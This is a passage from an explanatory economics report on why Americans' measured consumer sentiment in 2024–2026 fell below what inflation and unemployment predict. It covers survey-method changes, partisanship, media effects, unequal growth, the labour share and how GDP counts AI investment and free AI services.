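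Adding 8.9 points to the reading for September 2024 cuts the gap on the misery line from 21 points to 12. Chinn got a similar result in October 2024 with a model that used unemployment, inflation and the tone of the news. He fitted it to data from 2016 to March 2024 and estimated that the switch explained possibly less than half of the gap that followed. Hsu and Tedeschi, who disagree about whether to adjust the index, both told Axios that sentiment would be lower than expected with or without the adjustment.

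The switch could also explain some of the gap that the price models don't. Adding 8.9 points to the index to correct for it would remove most of the error in Morris's model for 2025 and 2026. But the model already fits 2024 almost exactly, and half of that year's readings came entirely from the web, so correcting them would introduce an error for 2024. Still, high prices and a changed survey together would account for more of the recent gap than prices alone.

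### Whether May 2026 was a record

Adding 8.9 points to the May 2026 reading would raise it to 53.7, above the telephone survey's 50.0 in June 2022, so it would no longer be a record low. Hsu (2026), in *Sentiment, Web-Based Data Collection, and Partisanship*, answered this objection by comparing web readings only with other web readings. The experimental web survey's reading was 46.3 in June 2022, so May 2026 was still the lowest by the same method.

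June 2022 and May 2026 are better described as a tie. The margin is only 1.5 points, well under the 4.8 needed for a significant monthly change in the Michigan survey, and before 2024 the web sample was much smaller than the official one.

Hsu's figures also suggest that a fixed correction of 8.9 points is too large when sentiment is very low, since the telephone and web readings in June 2022 were only 3.7 points apart. If the effect is instead proportional, and web interviewing lowers the index by 11% at any level, the May 2026 reading would have been about 50.3 by telephone, again almost the same as in June 2022. That would still be remarkable, because inflation was much lower in May 2026.

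### The Chicago Fed's composite index

In June 2026 the economists Brave, Henken and Jolley published a much larger estimate of the error in the Michigan index. Their Chicago Fed paper, *Reassessing the Relationship Between Consumer Sentiment and Spending*, starts from the weakening link between sentiment and spending, which has weakened more for the Michigan index than for the Conference Board's. The Michigan index's ten-year correlation with consumption growth averaged 0.69 before 2020 and is now close to zero. They tried to restore the link by correcting the Michigan index with other measures of sentiment.

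They used the monthly indexes from Michigan and the Conference Board and four daily ones. Morning Consult and Rasmussen Reports run daily surveys, the San Francisco Fed scores the tone of economic news, and Goldman Sachs scores the tone of social media. The method works like this:

1. Build a model of daily sentiment in which each measure depends on the past values of all of them.
2. Average the daily measures over the exact days of each Michigan and Conference Board survey. This matters because Michigan's survey periods overlap months, so some answers given in April count towards May.
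3. Treat each Michigan reading as the sum of true sentiment and an error. The error has to be peculiar to Michigan, and it has to persist, so that today's error is yesterday's plus a small random change.
4. Subtract the estimated error. What remains is the composite index, in the same units as the Michigan index.

Brave, Henken and Jolley did not give their model the date when Michigan changed its method. Even so, the estimated error averaged about zero before 2024 and turned negative early that year. It was about 10 points just after the switch, close to the Cummings and Tedeschi figure, and had grown to between 25 and 30 points by spring 2026.

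This correction closes more of the gap than any other. Applied to May 2026, it raises sentiment from 44.8 to between 70 and 75 and shrinks the gap on the misery line from 37 points to between 7 and 12. On this evidence, most of the recent collapse in sentiment did not happen, and Americans in 2026 were a little less happy with the economy than the data would predict, as they had been in early 2024.

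The three economists split the error into two parts. They estimate the first, which they label "vibes", by comparing the Michigan index with the Conference Board, news and social media indexes. It has lowered the Michigan index by 5 to 10 points throughout the years since 2018, so it can't explain a change in 2024. They suggest that the difference in questions may explain it, because the Conference Board asks more about jobs and the job market was mostly strong in those years. They attribute the second part to survey method and estimate it from the Michigan, Morning Consult and Rasmussen surveys. Before the switch, it raised the index by up to 15 points, which roughly offset the "vibes", and since then it has lowered the index by up to 20 points.

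They then forecast growth in consumer spending for the year to October 2026, using past spending, income, share prices, bond yields and one measure of sentiment. The forecast was 1.3% with the Michigan index and 2.0% with the composite. Spending had grown 2.1% in the year to April, so the first forecast implied a marked slowdown and the second almost none.

The authors are cautious about both forecasts because adding either measure of sentiment mostly made them worse when tested on past data. Adding the composite has helped only since late 2025, and the authors don't know whether that will last. They also doubt that web interviewing is the main cause of the error, because nearly all of the other measures come from online sources too, and Morning Consult asks the same questions as Michigan. They suspect an interaction between Michigan's method and its choice of topics, but they can't test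 that with their model.

The composite also calls for caution because Morning Consult supplies 93% of its information and the Michigan index only 2.3%. It is therefore nearly Morning Consult's poll in Michigan's units, and the 25 to 30 points mostly measure a disagreement between two polls. *Why Michigan Is Wrong* (Leer, 2026) put the difference at 9 points in October 2024 and 22 points in January 2026. Leer is Morning Consult's chief economist, and the company sells its data as an alternative to Michigan's. The article contrasts Morning Consult's 140,594 interviews over about five weeks with Michigan's 900 to 1,000, but a larger sample only reduces random error and does not help if a poll reaches the wrong mix of people.

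The model can't show which poll is right, because it treats any lasting change that appears only in the Michigan index as an error. The estimate would be the same if Michigan's random sample of addresses were picking up a real decline that other surveys missed. The switch to web interviewing, which ended in July 2024, also doesn't easily explain the size of the error. Michigan's years of parallel surveys suggested that the effect of web interviewing is fairly stable, so something else must have widened the gap between the two polls in 2025 and 2026.

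### Party loyalty

Politics is an obvious possible cause of the change in the surveys. The economist Claudia Sahm reports in Stay-at-Home Macro's *Consumer Sentiment Isn't Politics, but Politics Is Reshaping It* that sentiment was 55 points higher among Republicans than among Democrats in spring 2026. The party gap was less than 20 points in spring 2008. The 2026 gap between the top and bottom thirds by income was only 13 points.

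Democrats and Republicans switch places in economic sentiment when the presidency changes parties. Between October and December 2024, as Donald Trump won the election, sentiment fell from 91.4 to 70.9 among Democrats and rose from 53.6 to 81.6 among Republicans, according to Axios' *Democrats are gloomy about the economy, and Republicans are optimistic* (2024). The economy itself changed little in those two months. The partisan swings largely cancel out in the overall index, which rose only from 71.8 in November to 74 in December.

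Partisan differences stop cancelling out if the mix of respondents changes. Sahm calculates that if the parties' shares of the sample had stayed as they were in early 2024, the index would have been 7 points higher in spring 2026 and would not have hit a record low. Kevin Hassett, an economic adviser to Trump, went much further and called the index "just a political survey". He claimed that Democrats' sentiment had been well above 100 when inflation peaked under Biden, but it was 66.4 in June 2022, even in the telephone interviews, where answers were more positive.

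Figures that Hsu published in July 2026 show how much the mix matters. All of them come from web interviews.

| Group | June 2022 | May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| President's party | 62.8 | 84.6 |
| Independents | 40.7 | 40.6 |
| Opposing party | 31.3 | 32.8 |
| All respondents | 46.3 | 44.8 |

No group was noticeably gloomier in May 2026 than its counterpart had been in June 2022, and the president's party was much happier, yet the overall index was 1.5 points lower. If the president's party had made up a quarter of respondents both times, its 22-point gain would have raised the index by more than 5 points. The change in the mix of respondents therefore lowered the index by roughly 7 points, about the same as in Sahm's calculation. This estimate is approximate because about 10% of web respondents now give no party.

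If the sample has fewer Republicans because Michigan is failing to reach them, the record low is partly an error. Hsu argues that it isn't. The share of Republicans fell below its earlier range only in March 2025, eight months after the move to the web was complete and two months after Trump took office. Gallup also found Americans moving towards the Democrats in 2025. When Michigan interviews people again six or twelve months later, about one in five gives a different party.

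Hsu also checked where respondents live, since a county's politics change more slowly than a person's. Nationally, the share of people living in reliably Democratic counties is 8 to 10 percentage points larger than the share in reliably Republican ones. The difference was 22 points in the mobile phone surveys from 2015 to early 2024 and is under 10 in the web survey, so by this test the web sample is more representative. The test can't rule out that, within a Republican county, Democrats are now more willing to take part.

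If people who grow unhappy with the economy stop calling themselves Republicans, the remaining Republicans will look very cheerful, and holding the party shares fixed would remove a real fall in sentiment. Hsu points out that Michigan asks about party at the end of the interview, after the economic questions, so the answer may partly reflect what people think of a party's economic policies. The 7 points are therefore best read as an upper limit on how much the party mix distorts the index. Even if all 7 were error and none of it overlapped with the 8.9 points from the web, the two would explain only about 16 of the Chicago Fed's 25 to 30 points.

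There is also good evidence that people's mood worsened regardless of party. Sahm finds that sentiment fell among both Democrats and Republicans in 2026 as gasoline prices rose, and that independents who lean towards neither party have been getting gloomier since the pandemic. The University of Michigan's *Preliminary Results for October 2026* (2026) reports that people across the political spectrum thought the economy's path had weakened since the start of the year.

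The election of November 2026 produced another reversal, even though the presidency did not change hands. Democrats' and independents' expectations rose while Republicans' fell, although Chinn cautions in Econbrowser that only December's preliminary figures come entirely from after polling day. Hsu told Reuters, in a story carried by KSEV Radio, that expectations had improved while people's view of their current finances had slipped a little. So December's rise came from the questions about the future, on which the parties had just moved in opposite directions.

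Elections may be unusual in dividing households by party. *Uncovering Salience-Driven Dynamics in Consumer Confidence with Generative Social Simulation* (Lin, Yin and colleagues, 2026) used language models to simulate how different American households would respond to economic news. The simulation followed the Michigan index from 2014 to 2026 with an average error of about 3 points. Simulated households split by party over elections, but a jump in gasoline prices hit poorer households hardest, a fall in share prices hit shareholders, and layoffs hit younger and less educated workers. A follow-up survey of 1,034 adults also found groups diverging and individuals changing their views during major public events. The detailed pattern comes from simulated people, though, so it is only suggestive about real ones.

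### News and social media

Negative news coverage could lower sentiment without any change in people's lives, but the timing fits this explanation poorly. The San Francisco Fed's index of news tone had returned to roughly neutral by 2026, according to Morris, while the Michigan index was near its record low. Over the same period, the share of people who blamed high prices for their worsening finances stayed above 40%. The Chicago Fed economists also found that the tone of news and social media held up much better than the Michigan index after 2024.

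Morris tested more directly the objection that people who tell the Michigan survey that prices have hurt them may only be repeating what they heard on the news. Morris measured how well news tone predicted these answers, subtracted the predicted part, and checked whether the rest still predicted sentiment. News tone explained only about 14% of the variation in price worries. The part of those worries that news tone did not predict explained 71% of the variation in sentiment, compared with 58% for news tone alone.

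This is fairly strong evidence against the idea that price worries only reflect news coverage. It is weaker evidence that prices cause low sentiment, because someone in a bad mood for any reason may give gloomy answers throughout the survey. The news index also leaves out social media, as Morris acknowledges.

Morris also tested whether the media were making people anxious about prices. If they were, those who follow politics most closely should be the most anxious. In a poll of 1,567 people in October 2025, 41% of the least engaged named prices or inflation as the country's most important problem, compared with 25% of the most engaged. Each step up in engagement lowered the odds of naming prices by 13 to 15%, even among people with the same party, ideology, race and income. The less engaged were also more critical of Trump's handling of prices.

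These results count against the simplest version of the media explanation, but they can easily be read another way. People who follow politics closely have more problems to choose from, so they may name a court ruling or a war even if they are unhappy about prices. Morris concedes that neither question measures how people feel about their own finances. Morris measured social media use by how often people post or comment on politics, which misses anyone who scrolls through gloomy videos without replying. Media coverage probably isn't the main cause of the gap, though these tests don't exclude a modest effect.

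### How people's own finances shape their answers

Even people who ignore politics and the news have to answer Michigan's questions about the whole country. A Danish study suggests that people rely partly on what has happened to them. *Beliefs About the Economy are Excessively Sensitive to Household-Level Shocks* (Taubinsky, Butera and colleagues, 2026) linked a monthly government survey to official records of each respondent's income, assets and hospital visits. The researchers could therefore compare what people said about inflation with what had happened to their income, without relying on their memory of it. The survey is unusually good because Statistics Denmark draws 1,500 people at random each month and 64% of them reply.

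They estimated two relationships:

expected inflation = a + b × (change in household income)

actual inflation = c + d × (change in household income)

If people used their information correctly, b and d would be about equal. The value of d was almost exactly zero, since one family's pay rise has nothing to do with national prices. But b was large and negative, meaning that people whose income had fallen expected higher inflation. The pattern held for rich and poor households and for public employees, though it was weaker among graduates. Income changes from much further back had no such effect, so the pattern is unlikely to come from pessimists who also have bad luck with pay.

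People's beliefs about past inflation were even more strongly linked to their own income, which suggests that memory is involved. The researchers argue that a bad event brings other bad events to mind, including sharp price rises. To test this, they looked at emergency hospital visits, which are upsetting but unrelated to inflation. People surveyed in a month when they or a close relative had been to an emergency room reported higher past inflation and expected higher future inflation.

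The same people's expectations for their own household's finances over the next year were quite informative about how their income then changed. People's answers about the economy are a biased version of the same information, and the Michigan index combines both kinds of answer.

The bias can't open a gap by itself, because in a normal year some households gain and others lose, and their errors about the country roughly cancel in the average. But if many households lose a little at once, they will rate both their own finances and the whole economy lower, and the index will fall by more than their losses would justify. The study measured beliefs about inflation in Denmark, so applying its findings to American answers about good and bad times is an inference. The bias might also help explain why the price surge of 2021 and 2022 still matters to people, if every new setback reminds them of it.

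### Sentiment after the adjustment

The size of the remaining gap depends on which correction one accepts. In Econbrowser's *Reassessing the Relationship Between Consumer Sentiment and Spending*, Chinn noted that sentiment measured by the composite index was fairly high and not much lower than in early 2024. Chinn later found in Econbrowser that sentiment was still low in December 2026, but that finding relies on the smaller Cummings and Tedeschi adjustment. Gallup's index, which does not depend on Michigan's method, was also still below its level before the war with Iran.

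A comparison with March 2024, the last month of telephone-only interviews, supports the December conclusion. The Michigan index was 79.4 that month, and unemployment and inflation were each only about 0.2 points lower than in November 2026. Adding the 8.9 points to December's preliminary reading of 55.7 gives 64.6, which is still about 15 points below the March 2024 level.

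## The view that growth is real but reaches too few people

Even after corrections for the change of survey method, Americans rate the economy lower than they did in early 2024, though it is doing well by the usual measure. Brown (2026), in *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*, reported that output grew at an annual rate of 4.3% between July and September 2026, nearly twice as fast as in the quarter before. Some economists think both the growth and the pessimism are real because most of the new income goes to people who own companies and shares, leaving most households little reason to feel better. There is good evidence that income is shifting toward these owners. But the sentiment gap is widest among better-off people, who should be pleased if this explanation is right.

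### How a total can grow while the middle stands still

GDP is a total, so it can grow even if only one household gains. Take ten households with yearly incomes of $20,000, $30,000, $40,000, $50,000, $60,000, $70,000, $80,000, $100,000, $150,000 and $400,000. Together they receive $1 million, so the mean is $100,000. The median, halfway between the fifth and sixth households, is $65,000. The next year the richest household receives $60,000 more in dividends and the other incomes stay the same. Total income and the mean both grow 6%, but the median doesn't change. If the other nine households had each lost $1,000, the total would still have grown 5.1%.

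The richest of the ten households has 40% of the income, and so 40% of the weight in the total, but it would be only one respondent in ten in a sentiment survey such as the Michigan index. Suppose an interviewer asks all ten whether they are better off than a year ago. If one has gained and nine have seen no change, the score for that question is 110. If one has gained and nine have each lost $1,000, the score is 20, although total income grew more than 5% in both cases.

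The real figures follow the same pattern but are less extreme. According to Brookings' *The economy isn't getting better for most Americans* (2019), US national income grew by nearly 60% between 1979 and 2016. After taxes and government benefits, incomes rose 22% for the bottom half and 100% for the top tenth. In 2014, national income grew 2.3%, but incomes grew only 1.5% for the bottom 90% and about 5% for the top 1%.

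### What data centres use up

GDP is also "gross", meaning it does not subtract the wear on machines and buildings. This matters more for data centres than for most investments because their chips go out of date quickly. Suppose a company spends $10 billion on chips that last five years. Each year it sells $3 billion of computing, pays $0.5 billion for electricity and other supplies, and pays $0.2 billion in wages. It adds $2.5 billion to GDP, but it needs $2 billion of that to replace the chips, so its net output is only $0.5 billion. Wages are 8% of its contribution to GDP and 40% of its net output.

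Depreciation across the US economy was about $3.5 trillion in 2019, or 16% of GDP, according to *Perspectives on the Labor Share* (Karabarbounis, 2023). The depreciation rate has been rising as firms have shifted their investment toward software and computers. If chips become a larger part of the country's capital, firms will spend a larger share of GDP on replacing them, leaving a smaller share for households to live on.

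Net output has a weakness too, because statisticians have to estimate depreciation. If the chips in the example last seven years instead of five, net output more than doubles, to about $1.07 billion. Karabarbounis prefers gross figures partly for this reason.

### AI investment before and after imports

When calculating GDP, statisticians count a company's new servers as investment but subtract any that it imports. So if a company spends $100 million on a data centre, including $80 million on imported chips, investment rises by $100 million, imports rise by $80 million and GDP rises by $20 million. The Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Advance Estimate), 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) calls imports "a subtraction in the calculation of GDP". This subtraction only removes spending already counted as investment, so it is misleading to say that imports drag growth down, as news reports often do.

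Business investment is about a seventh of GDP, so dividing its growth by seven gives its rough contribution to GDP growth. The second-quarter figures below come from Wiseman (2026), *'The economy is increasingly reliant on AI gains'*, and the third-quarter figures come from a Chinese news report, Niu (2026), *美国三季度GDP增速大幅上修至4.3%*.

| | April–June 2026 | July–September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| GDP growth, annual rate (%) | 2.2 | 4.3 |
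| Growth in business investment, annual rate (%) | 9 | 16.1 |
| Rough contribution of business investment (points) | 1.3 | 2.3 |
| Effect of subtracting imports (points) | −1.7 | −2.6 |

By Niu's figures, equipment, software and buildings accounted for a little over 80% of the growth in business investment in the third quarter, or about 1.9 points of GDP growth. These categories also include aircraft, farm machinery and offices, so 1.9 points is roughly the most that AI investment could have added before subtracting imports. Subtracting all imports from AI investment would take away too much, because imports also include cars and clothes.

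Menzie Chinn made a closer comparison in November 2026, of investment in computers and software with imports of computing equipment and semiconductors. According to EconoTimes' *AI Investment Pullback Could Slow U.S. Consumption Through Falling Stock Values* (2026), Chinn found that the two could nearly cancel out, even after adding estimates of data-centre construction through 2025. Estimates of AI investment's direct contribution to recent growth therefore range from about zero when imports are subtracted to just under 2 percentage points when they are not.

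Some of the measured growth also comes from price estimates. The government first put third-quarter growth at 3.4%. IANS's *US revises third-quarter growth up to 4.3 pc* (2026) reports that software accounted for much of the upward revision to investment, mainly because statisticians had new data on software prices. If a firm's software spending rises 10% and statisticians estimate that software prices rose 2% instead of 5%, real investment grows by about 8% instead of 5%. This is a proper way to measure output, but it won't make households feel better off.

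### Consumer spending and share prices

If AI investment adds little to GDP once imports are subtracted, most of the growth has to come from elsewhere. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy and grew at an annual rate of 4.2% in the third quarter of 2026, so it added roughly 2.9 percentage points to GDP growth. It is harder to tell which households did the spending, but share prices are some evidence.

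Chinn cites a 2026 estimate by Bigot and Espic that consumers spend an extra 2.7 cents for each dollar their shares gain. On that basis, rising share prices produced about half of the 2% growth in US consumption in 2025. If share prices rose 15%, a household with $1 million in shares would spend about $4,000 more in a year, while one with $5,000 in shares would spend about $20 more.

The wealthiest 20% of households own nearly 93% of all stock, according to calculations by the economist Edward Wolff cited in *Economist behind K-shaped economy sees a 'sea of despair'* (Rogelberg, 2025). If all shareholders spend the same 2.7 cents of each extra dollar, the share gains of the richest fifth alone account for nearly half of the growth in consumption in 2025. The richest fifth also did some of the spending in the other half. Wealthy people probably spend less of each extra dollar than others do,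 which would make their contribution somewhat smaller.

Companies linked to AI produced about three-quarters of the S&P 500's returns between ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and late 2025. If those companies account for a similar share of the 2025 gains, AI added about half a percentage point to GDP growth that year by making shareholders richer. That may be more than data-centre construction added. Michael Pearce of Oxford Economics told Wiseman that growth increasingly relies on AI gains that raise the spending power of higher-income households.

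This is the main evidence for a K-shaped economy, in which better-off households gain while poorer ones stagnate or lose. An anonymous Twitter user called Ivan the K came up with the idea during the pandemic, and the economist Peter Atwater popularised it. By late 2025, Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta data also supported it. Wage growth for the lowest-paid quarter of workers was at its weakest in about a decade, while pay was growing fastest at the top.

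Households in the lower half of the K still benefit somewhat from the upper half, because shareholders spend their gains in restaurants and on building work, which gives other people jobs. Niu notes that layoffs are at historically low levels, which has helped households without shares keep spending.

### The labour share

Pay and benefits made up 49.6% of gross domestic income in the third quarter of 2026, according to International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026). That puts 2026 on course to be the first year since records began in 1929 in which workers receive less than half of the country's income. This share can shrink even while pay rises, if profits grow faster.

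The labour share has several definitions, and the choice makes a large difference. In 2019 American employees received $11,448 billion in pay and benefits. Dividing that by different totals from the same national accounts gives four quite different answers:

| Pay and benefits as a share of | Total in 2019 ($ billion) | Labour share (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GDP | 21,521 | 53 |
| GDP without self-employed income and production taxes | 18,487 | 62 |
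| National income after depreciation | 18,281 | 63 |
| National income after depreciation, without self-employed income and production taxes | 15,247 | 75 |

Self-employed income is hard to classify because it mixes pay with a return on property. Karabarbounis gives the example of an Uber driver, who earns something for driving and something for supplying the car, but reports only one figure to the tax authorities. In the first row of the table, all such income counts as capital income, which Karabarbounis considers the least satisfactory choice. The Bureau of Labor Statistics instead assumes that self-employed people earn the same hourly wage as employees. Karabarbounis prefers to assume that their income divides between pay and property in the same way as everyone else's.

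Housing lowers labour's share of GDP because almost all of its output is rent, including the rent that homeowners in effect pay themselves. When rents rise, labour's share shrinks even if no employer has gained anything. The Bureau of Labor Statistics leaves out owner-occupied housing and government, so its measure covers about three-quarters of the economy. Its *Productivity and Costs* (2026) gives a labour share of 53.0% for the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947.

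Depreciation also lowers the measured labour share when firms buy more short-lived equipment, as in the data-centre example. So only part of the money that no longer goes to workers is available for anyone else to spend.

Taxes can change the labour share without changing anybody's income. Since the 1980s many American businesses have adopted legal forms in which profits pass straight to the owners, who pay personal income tax on them. A dentist who owns a practice can then take less in salary and more in profit. The tax authorities require a "reasonable wage", but Platypus Economics' *No, the K-shaped economy isn't over* points out that this standard is loose and that owners tend to choose the wage that lowers their taxes. *The Rise of Pass-Throughs and the Decline of the Labor Share* (Smith, Yagan and colleagues, 2022) attributes a third of the fall in the corporate labour share between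 1978 and 2017 to the change in legal forms. The University of Chicago's Becker Friedman Institute puts the whole fall at five percentage points, from 62.9% to 57.9%, so about 3.4 points remain after the correction.

The decline in pay's share of the economy is therefore real, but smaller than it looks. If pay still made up the same share as in 2019, 53% on the table's simplest measure, total pay would be about $1.2 trillion a year higher in today's economy of around $33 trillion. That is about $7,000 for each worker, though some of the money now goes to replacing equipment and some to owners who would once have called it salary.

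AI has probably not caused much of the fall in labor's share of US income so far. The share stayed between 60% and 65% for decades after the Second World War and began to fall in 2001, according to a speech by the Federal Reserve's Michael Barr reported in EconoTimes' *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (2026). *The Post-COVID Decline in the Labor Share* (2026), by New York Fed economists in Liberty Street Economics, finds that the share had fallen 1.6 points below its pre-pandemic level, that the whole decline happened within industries, and that it resembled the declines in earlier recoveries. If AI were the cause, one might expect the fall to be concentrated in a few industries that use it heavily, although the study's fourteen broad sectors would not show this well. The data company Haver Analytics says of the widely expected AI-driven fall that "it hasn't happened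 yet".

Politicians and journalists have been quick to link the labour share's record low to the public mood. CBS News ran a story titled *This number helps explain why many Americans are down on the economy*, and Representative Ro Khanna calls the decline the central economic issue of our time. ITIF, a technology policy think tank, disputes in *The False Panic Over Workers' Declining Share of Income* that the figure shows an economy rigged against workers. Few people know what the labour share is, so it can affect their mood only through their pay.

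### How productivity and typical pay part

Jared Bernstein gives a simple formula in *What's Up, i.e. Down, With the Labor Share?*:

change in labour share = growth in pay − inflation − growth in productivity

The labour share falls when output per hour grows faster than real hourly pay. In the year to the third quarter of 2026, output per hour in US businesses outside farming rose 2.1% and real hourly pay, including benefits, rose 1.0%. At those rates, the labour share should have shrunk by about 1.1%, or roughly 0.6 percentage points on a share of 53%.

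This is only approximate, because the Bureau adjusts pay for consumer prices, while the labour share depends on the prices businesses charge for everything they produce, including machinery and software. Hourly pay before inflation rose 4.5% over the year, so the labour cost of each unit of output rose 2.4%. If businesses had raised their prices by 2.4% too, the labour share would not have changed. An hour's pay would still have bought workers only 1.0% more, because the prices of the things they buy, such as gasoline, had risen faster.

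Average pay can also rise without typical pay rising. If a firm pays nine people $50,000 and a manager $150,000, and gives only the manager a $30,000 raise, average pay rises 5% and the median stays at $50,000. Bernstein therefore recommends comparing productivity with the real pay of the median worker. This comparison comes closest to what most people experience, and it shows that middle-wage workers have fallen well behind the growth of the economy.

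Since the pandemic, real hourly wages have grown much more slowly than profits or productivity. Bernstein quotes the journalist Greg Ip, who calculated that real hourly wages had risen 3% since the end of 2019 while profits had risen 50%. Productivity rose about 15% over roughly the same period.

This may not explain the sentiment gap, because the timing doesn't match well. Real hourly pay barely grew in 2023, then rose 2.2% in 2024 and 1.4% in 2025, yet the gap widened sharply over those last two years. The timing matches better in the second quarter of 2026, when real hourly pay was falling at an annual rate of 1.9% and sentiment hit its record low.

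### Sentiment among rich and poor households

If the gap between statistics and sentiment arose because growth reaches too few people, it should be largest among poorer households. In March 2026 an economics blogger who writes as besttrousers checked this using the University of Michigan's sentiment figures for each third of households by income. The blogger predicted sentiment from unemployment, inflation and interest rates, and found that actual sentiment had fallen far below the prediction in all three groups. The gap was generally smallest for the bottom third.

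Before 2020 the index averaged 95 for the top third, 88 for the middle third and 78 for the bottom third. By March 2026 the gap between top and bottom had shrunk from 17 points to 9. Richer households were still more positive than poorer ones, but their sentiment had fallen further.

Part of this may be arithmetic, because an equal proportional fall takes more points from a group that started higher. Sentiment overall was 55.5 in March, about 64% of the average of the three earlier figures. If every group had lost the same proportion, the top third would have been at about 61 and the bottom third at about 50, a difference of 11 points, which is close to the 9 that besttrousers found. The safest reading is that rich and poor lost about the same proportion of their earlier optimism. That is still a problem for the view, which predicts that the poor lost more and that people whose shares were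 soaring lost little.

Pay at the bottom doesn't fit the view either, at least for the early years of the gap. David Autor, Arindrajit Dube and Annie McGrew found that real wages for low-paid workers rose strongly during the pandemic. These workers kept their gains through the high inflation that followed, while middle and high earners did not. Besttrousers suggests that the gains annoyed better-off people, who were used to cheap childcare, restaurant meals and home help. Nobody has tested this idea, and it can't explain why the low-paid workers who gained were unhappy too.

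More recent figures give more support to the idea of a K-shaped economy. Rogelberg reports that falling share prices in 2022 and the tariff announcements of April 2025 lowered sentiment among both rich and poor, but that by October 2025 low earners were much less confident than high earners. Wage growth for low earners had slowed sharply by then. In October 2026 the University of Michigan found steep drops among lower-income people and those with smaller stock portfolios, who have less money to absorb higher prices. Its measure of current conditions, which includes people's present finances, fell 12% in a month. The overall index slipped only 1.8 points, because expectations rose a little.

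Even so, the 13-point gap Claudia Sahm found between the top and bottom thirds in spring 2026 was smaller than the 17-point gap in the years before the pandemic.

### What the view must explain

In the simplest version of this view, GDP looks good because a few people are getting rich, while the public judges the economy by its own finances. That would explain a gap between sentiment and GDP, but sentiment is also far below the misery line, which doesn't include GDP, share prices or profits. To explain that second gap, supporters of the view have to show that low unemployment is no longer as good a sign for workers as it used to be. They could argue that people with jobs are getting smaller raises or are afraid to leave, or that hiring has slowed in occupations exposed to AI.

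People who hold this view also have to explain the timing. Most income growth went to the top between 1979 and 2016, and the labour share had been falling since 2001, but the misery line still fitted sentiment well in the years before 2020. Unequal growth did not open a gap in those years, so something else must have changed around 2021, and the obvious candidate is the jump in prices. Households whose pay has lagged productivity for twenty years may not notice until the cost of groceries rises by a fifth, and then they have no earlier gains to fall back on. It is plausible that unequal growth made the price shock hurt more and last longer, but that would make inequality a background condition instead of the trigger.

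The unhappiness of richer households needs a separate explanation. Party loyalty could explain some of it, and so could high prices, which rich people dislike even if they can afford them. Better-off people may also worry more about the country's future, which the Michigan survey asks about too. None of these reasons has much to do with who receives the growth.

This view fits the past year or so best, when wage growth had weakened for the lowest-paid workers, share prices were supporting much of the spending, and models based on price levels left the most unexplained. If it is right about that period, sentiment among poorer households should keep falling relative to sentiment among richer ones until the gap between them exceeds its old level of 17 points.

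## The view that official statistics miss much of what AI gives people

Economists who think growth reaches too few people usually accept the growth figures. Others think the figures are too low, because GDP values things at the price people pay and most users of AI chatbots pay nothing. If GDP leaves out a lot, Americans may be better off than the statistics show, and pessimistic survey answers don't necessarily mean that their lives are getting worse. GDP clearly leaves out most of what people get from AI at home, but it is less clear how much that is worth, and the missing benefits do little to explain why people are unhappy.

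### What falls outside GDP

The production boundary separates the activities that national accountants count from those they leave out. Paid work falls inside it. Nguyen points out in *What is generative AI worth?* that volunteering and unpaid care for children or elderly parents fall outside. When a family hires a cleaner, GDP rises, and it falls again if the family goes back to doing the cleaning, even though the house is just as clean.

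Free services pose a similar problem, because the accounts enter them in household consumption at a price of zero. *Making AI Count* (Coyle and Poquiz, 2025) reports that ChatGPT had about 400 million weekly users and 15.5 million subscribers to its standard paid service in spring 2025. More than 90% of users were therefore getting a service that added nothing to measured household consumption.

GDP includes the subscriptions and advertising that help pay for free services. But advertisers pay for the number of people who see an advert, regardless of how much those people value the page it appears on. Advertising revenue is therefore a poor guide to what a free service is worth to its users, and some free services, such as Wikipedia, carry no advertising.

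### A free chatbot in place of a tax adviser

Suppose a household pays an adviser $200 to prepare its tax return. The next year it uses a free chatbot and spends two hours on the return, which it values at $50. The return is just as good, so the household is $150 better off. The effect on GDP depends on what the household does with the $200.

| Use of the $200 | Change in GDP | Change in GDP plus the household's $150 gain |
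|---|---|---|
| Stays in the bank | −$200 | −$50 |
| Pays for restaurant meals | $0 | +$150 |

If the household keeps the money it used to spend on tax advice, GDP falls although the household has gained. If it spends the money on restaurant meals instead, GDP stays the same, although the household now has both a tax return and the meals. Real GDP would rise if statisticians treated the chatbot as tax advice whose price had dropped to zero. But the usual method compares only goods on sale in both years, so it leaves out the price drop.

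The adviser loses $200 either way, which is why the first row is still negative after adding the household's gain. Economists can easily overlook this loss when they total the benefits of free AI. The adviser gets some hours back but has to find another way to earn money in that time.

Coyle and Poquiz expect the same to happen on a larger scale. If chatbots assess patients accurately or speed up legal work, there may be fewer recorded transactions while people are served as well or better, so measured output could fall as welfare rises. They also point to public services, which statisticians often value by what they cost to provide. A benefits office that handles the same claims with fewer staff hours can then appear to produce less.

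Counting housework doesn't necessarily capture what people gain from AI. The United States publishes an account of household production separate from GDP, but accounts of this kind value housework mainly by the hours people spend on it. At $20 an hour, ten hours of cooking and cleaning count as $200. If a robot cuts the work to six hours, the figure drops to $120, even though the meals and the cleaning are the same.

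### Better quality, and AI that firms buy

Quality improvements enter real output only through price indices. If a software company adds an AI assistant to a $20 program and keeps the price the same, revenue doesn't change. If statisticians judge the program to be 10% better, they will record a price fall of about 9% and a 10% rise in real output. If they miss the improvement, they will record no change in either.

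The choice of price index makes a large difference to measured AI output. In *Measuring the AI Economy*, Korinek and McKelvey (2026) tracked the lowest price for a given level of performance on standard tests. After allowing for the longer answers that newer models write, the price fell about 94% a year. Official statisticians rarely record price falls of more than 20–30% a year, even for semiconductors. American spending on AI computing grew about 2.4-fold in 2025, while the price of AI output fell to roughly a sixteenth of its earlier level. On this measure, the amount of AI output that users received grew nearly 40-fold.

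Little of this shows up in GDP, partly because firms buy much of the output. The accounts treat AI that a firm buys as an intermediate input, like the timber in the chair from the first section, because the price of the final product already includes its cost. If a law firm pays $10,000 for AI and does the same work for the same fees, the AI company adds $10,000 to GDP and the law firm adds $10,000 less. GDP rises only if the firm does more work, or better work that price indices capture.

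If all the improvement in AI had passed straight into final products, real GDP growth would have been 2 percentage points higher in 2024 and 4 percentage points higher in 2025, by Korinek and McKelvey's calculation. These are upper limits, and Korinek and McKelvey don't think the error is yet large enough to change the headline figures much. Test scores are also a doubtful guide to usefulness, since somebody who wants a recipe gains little from a model's ability to solve graduate physics problems.

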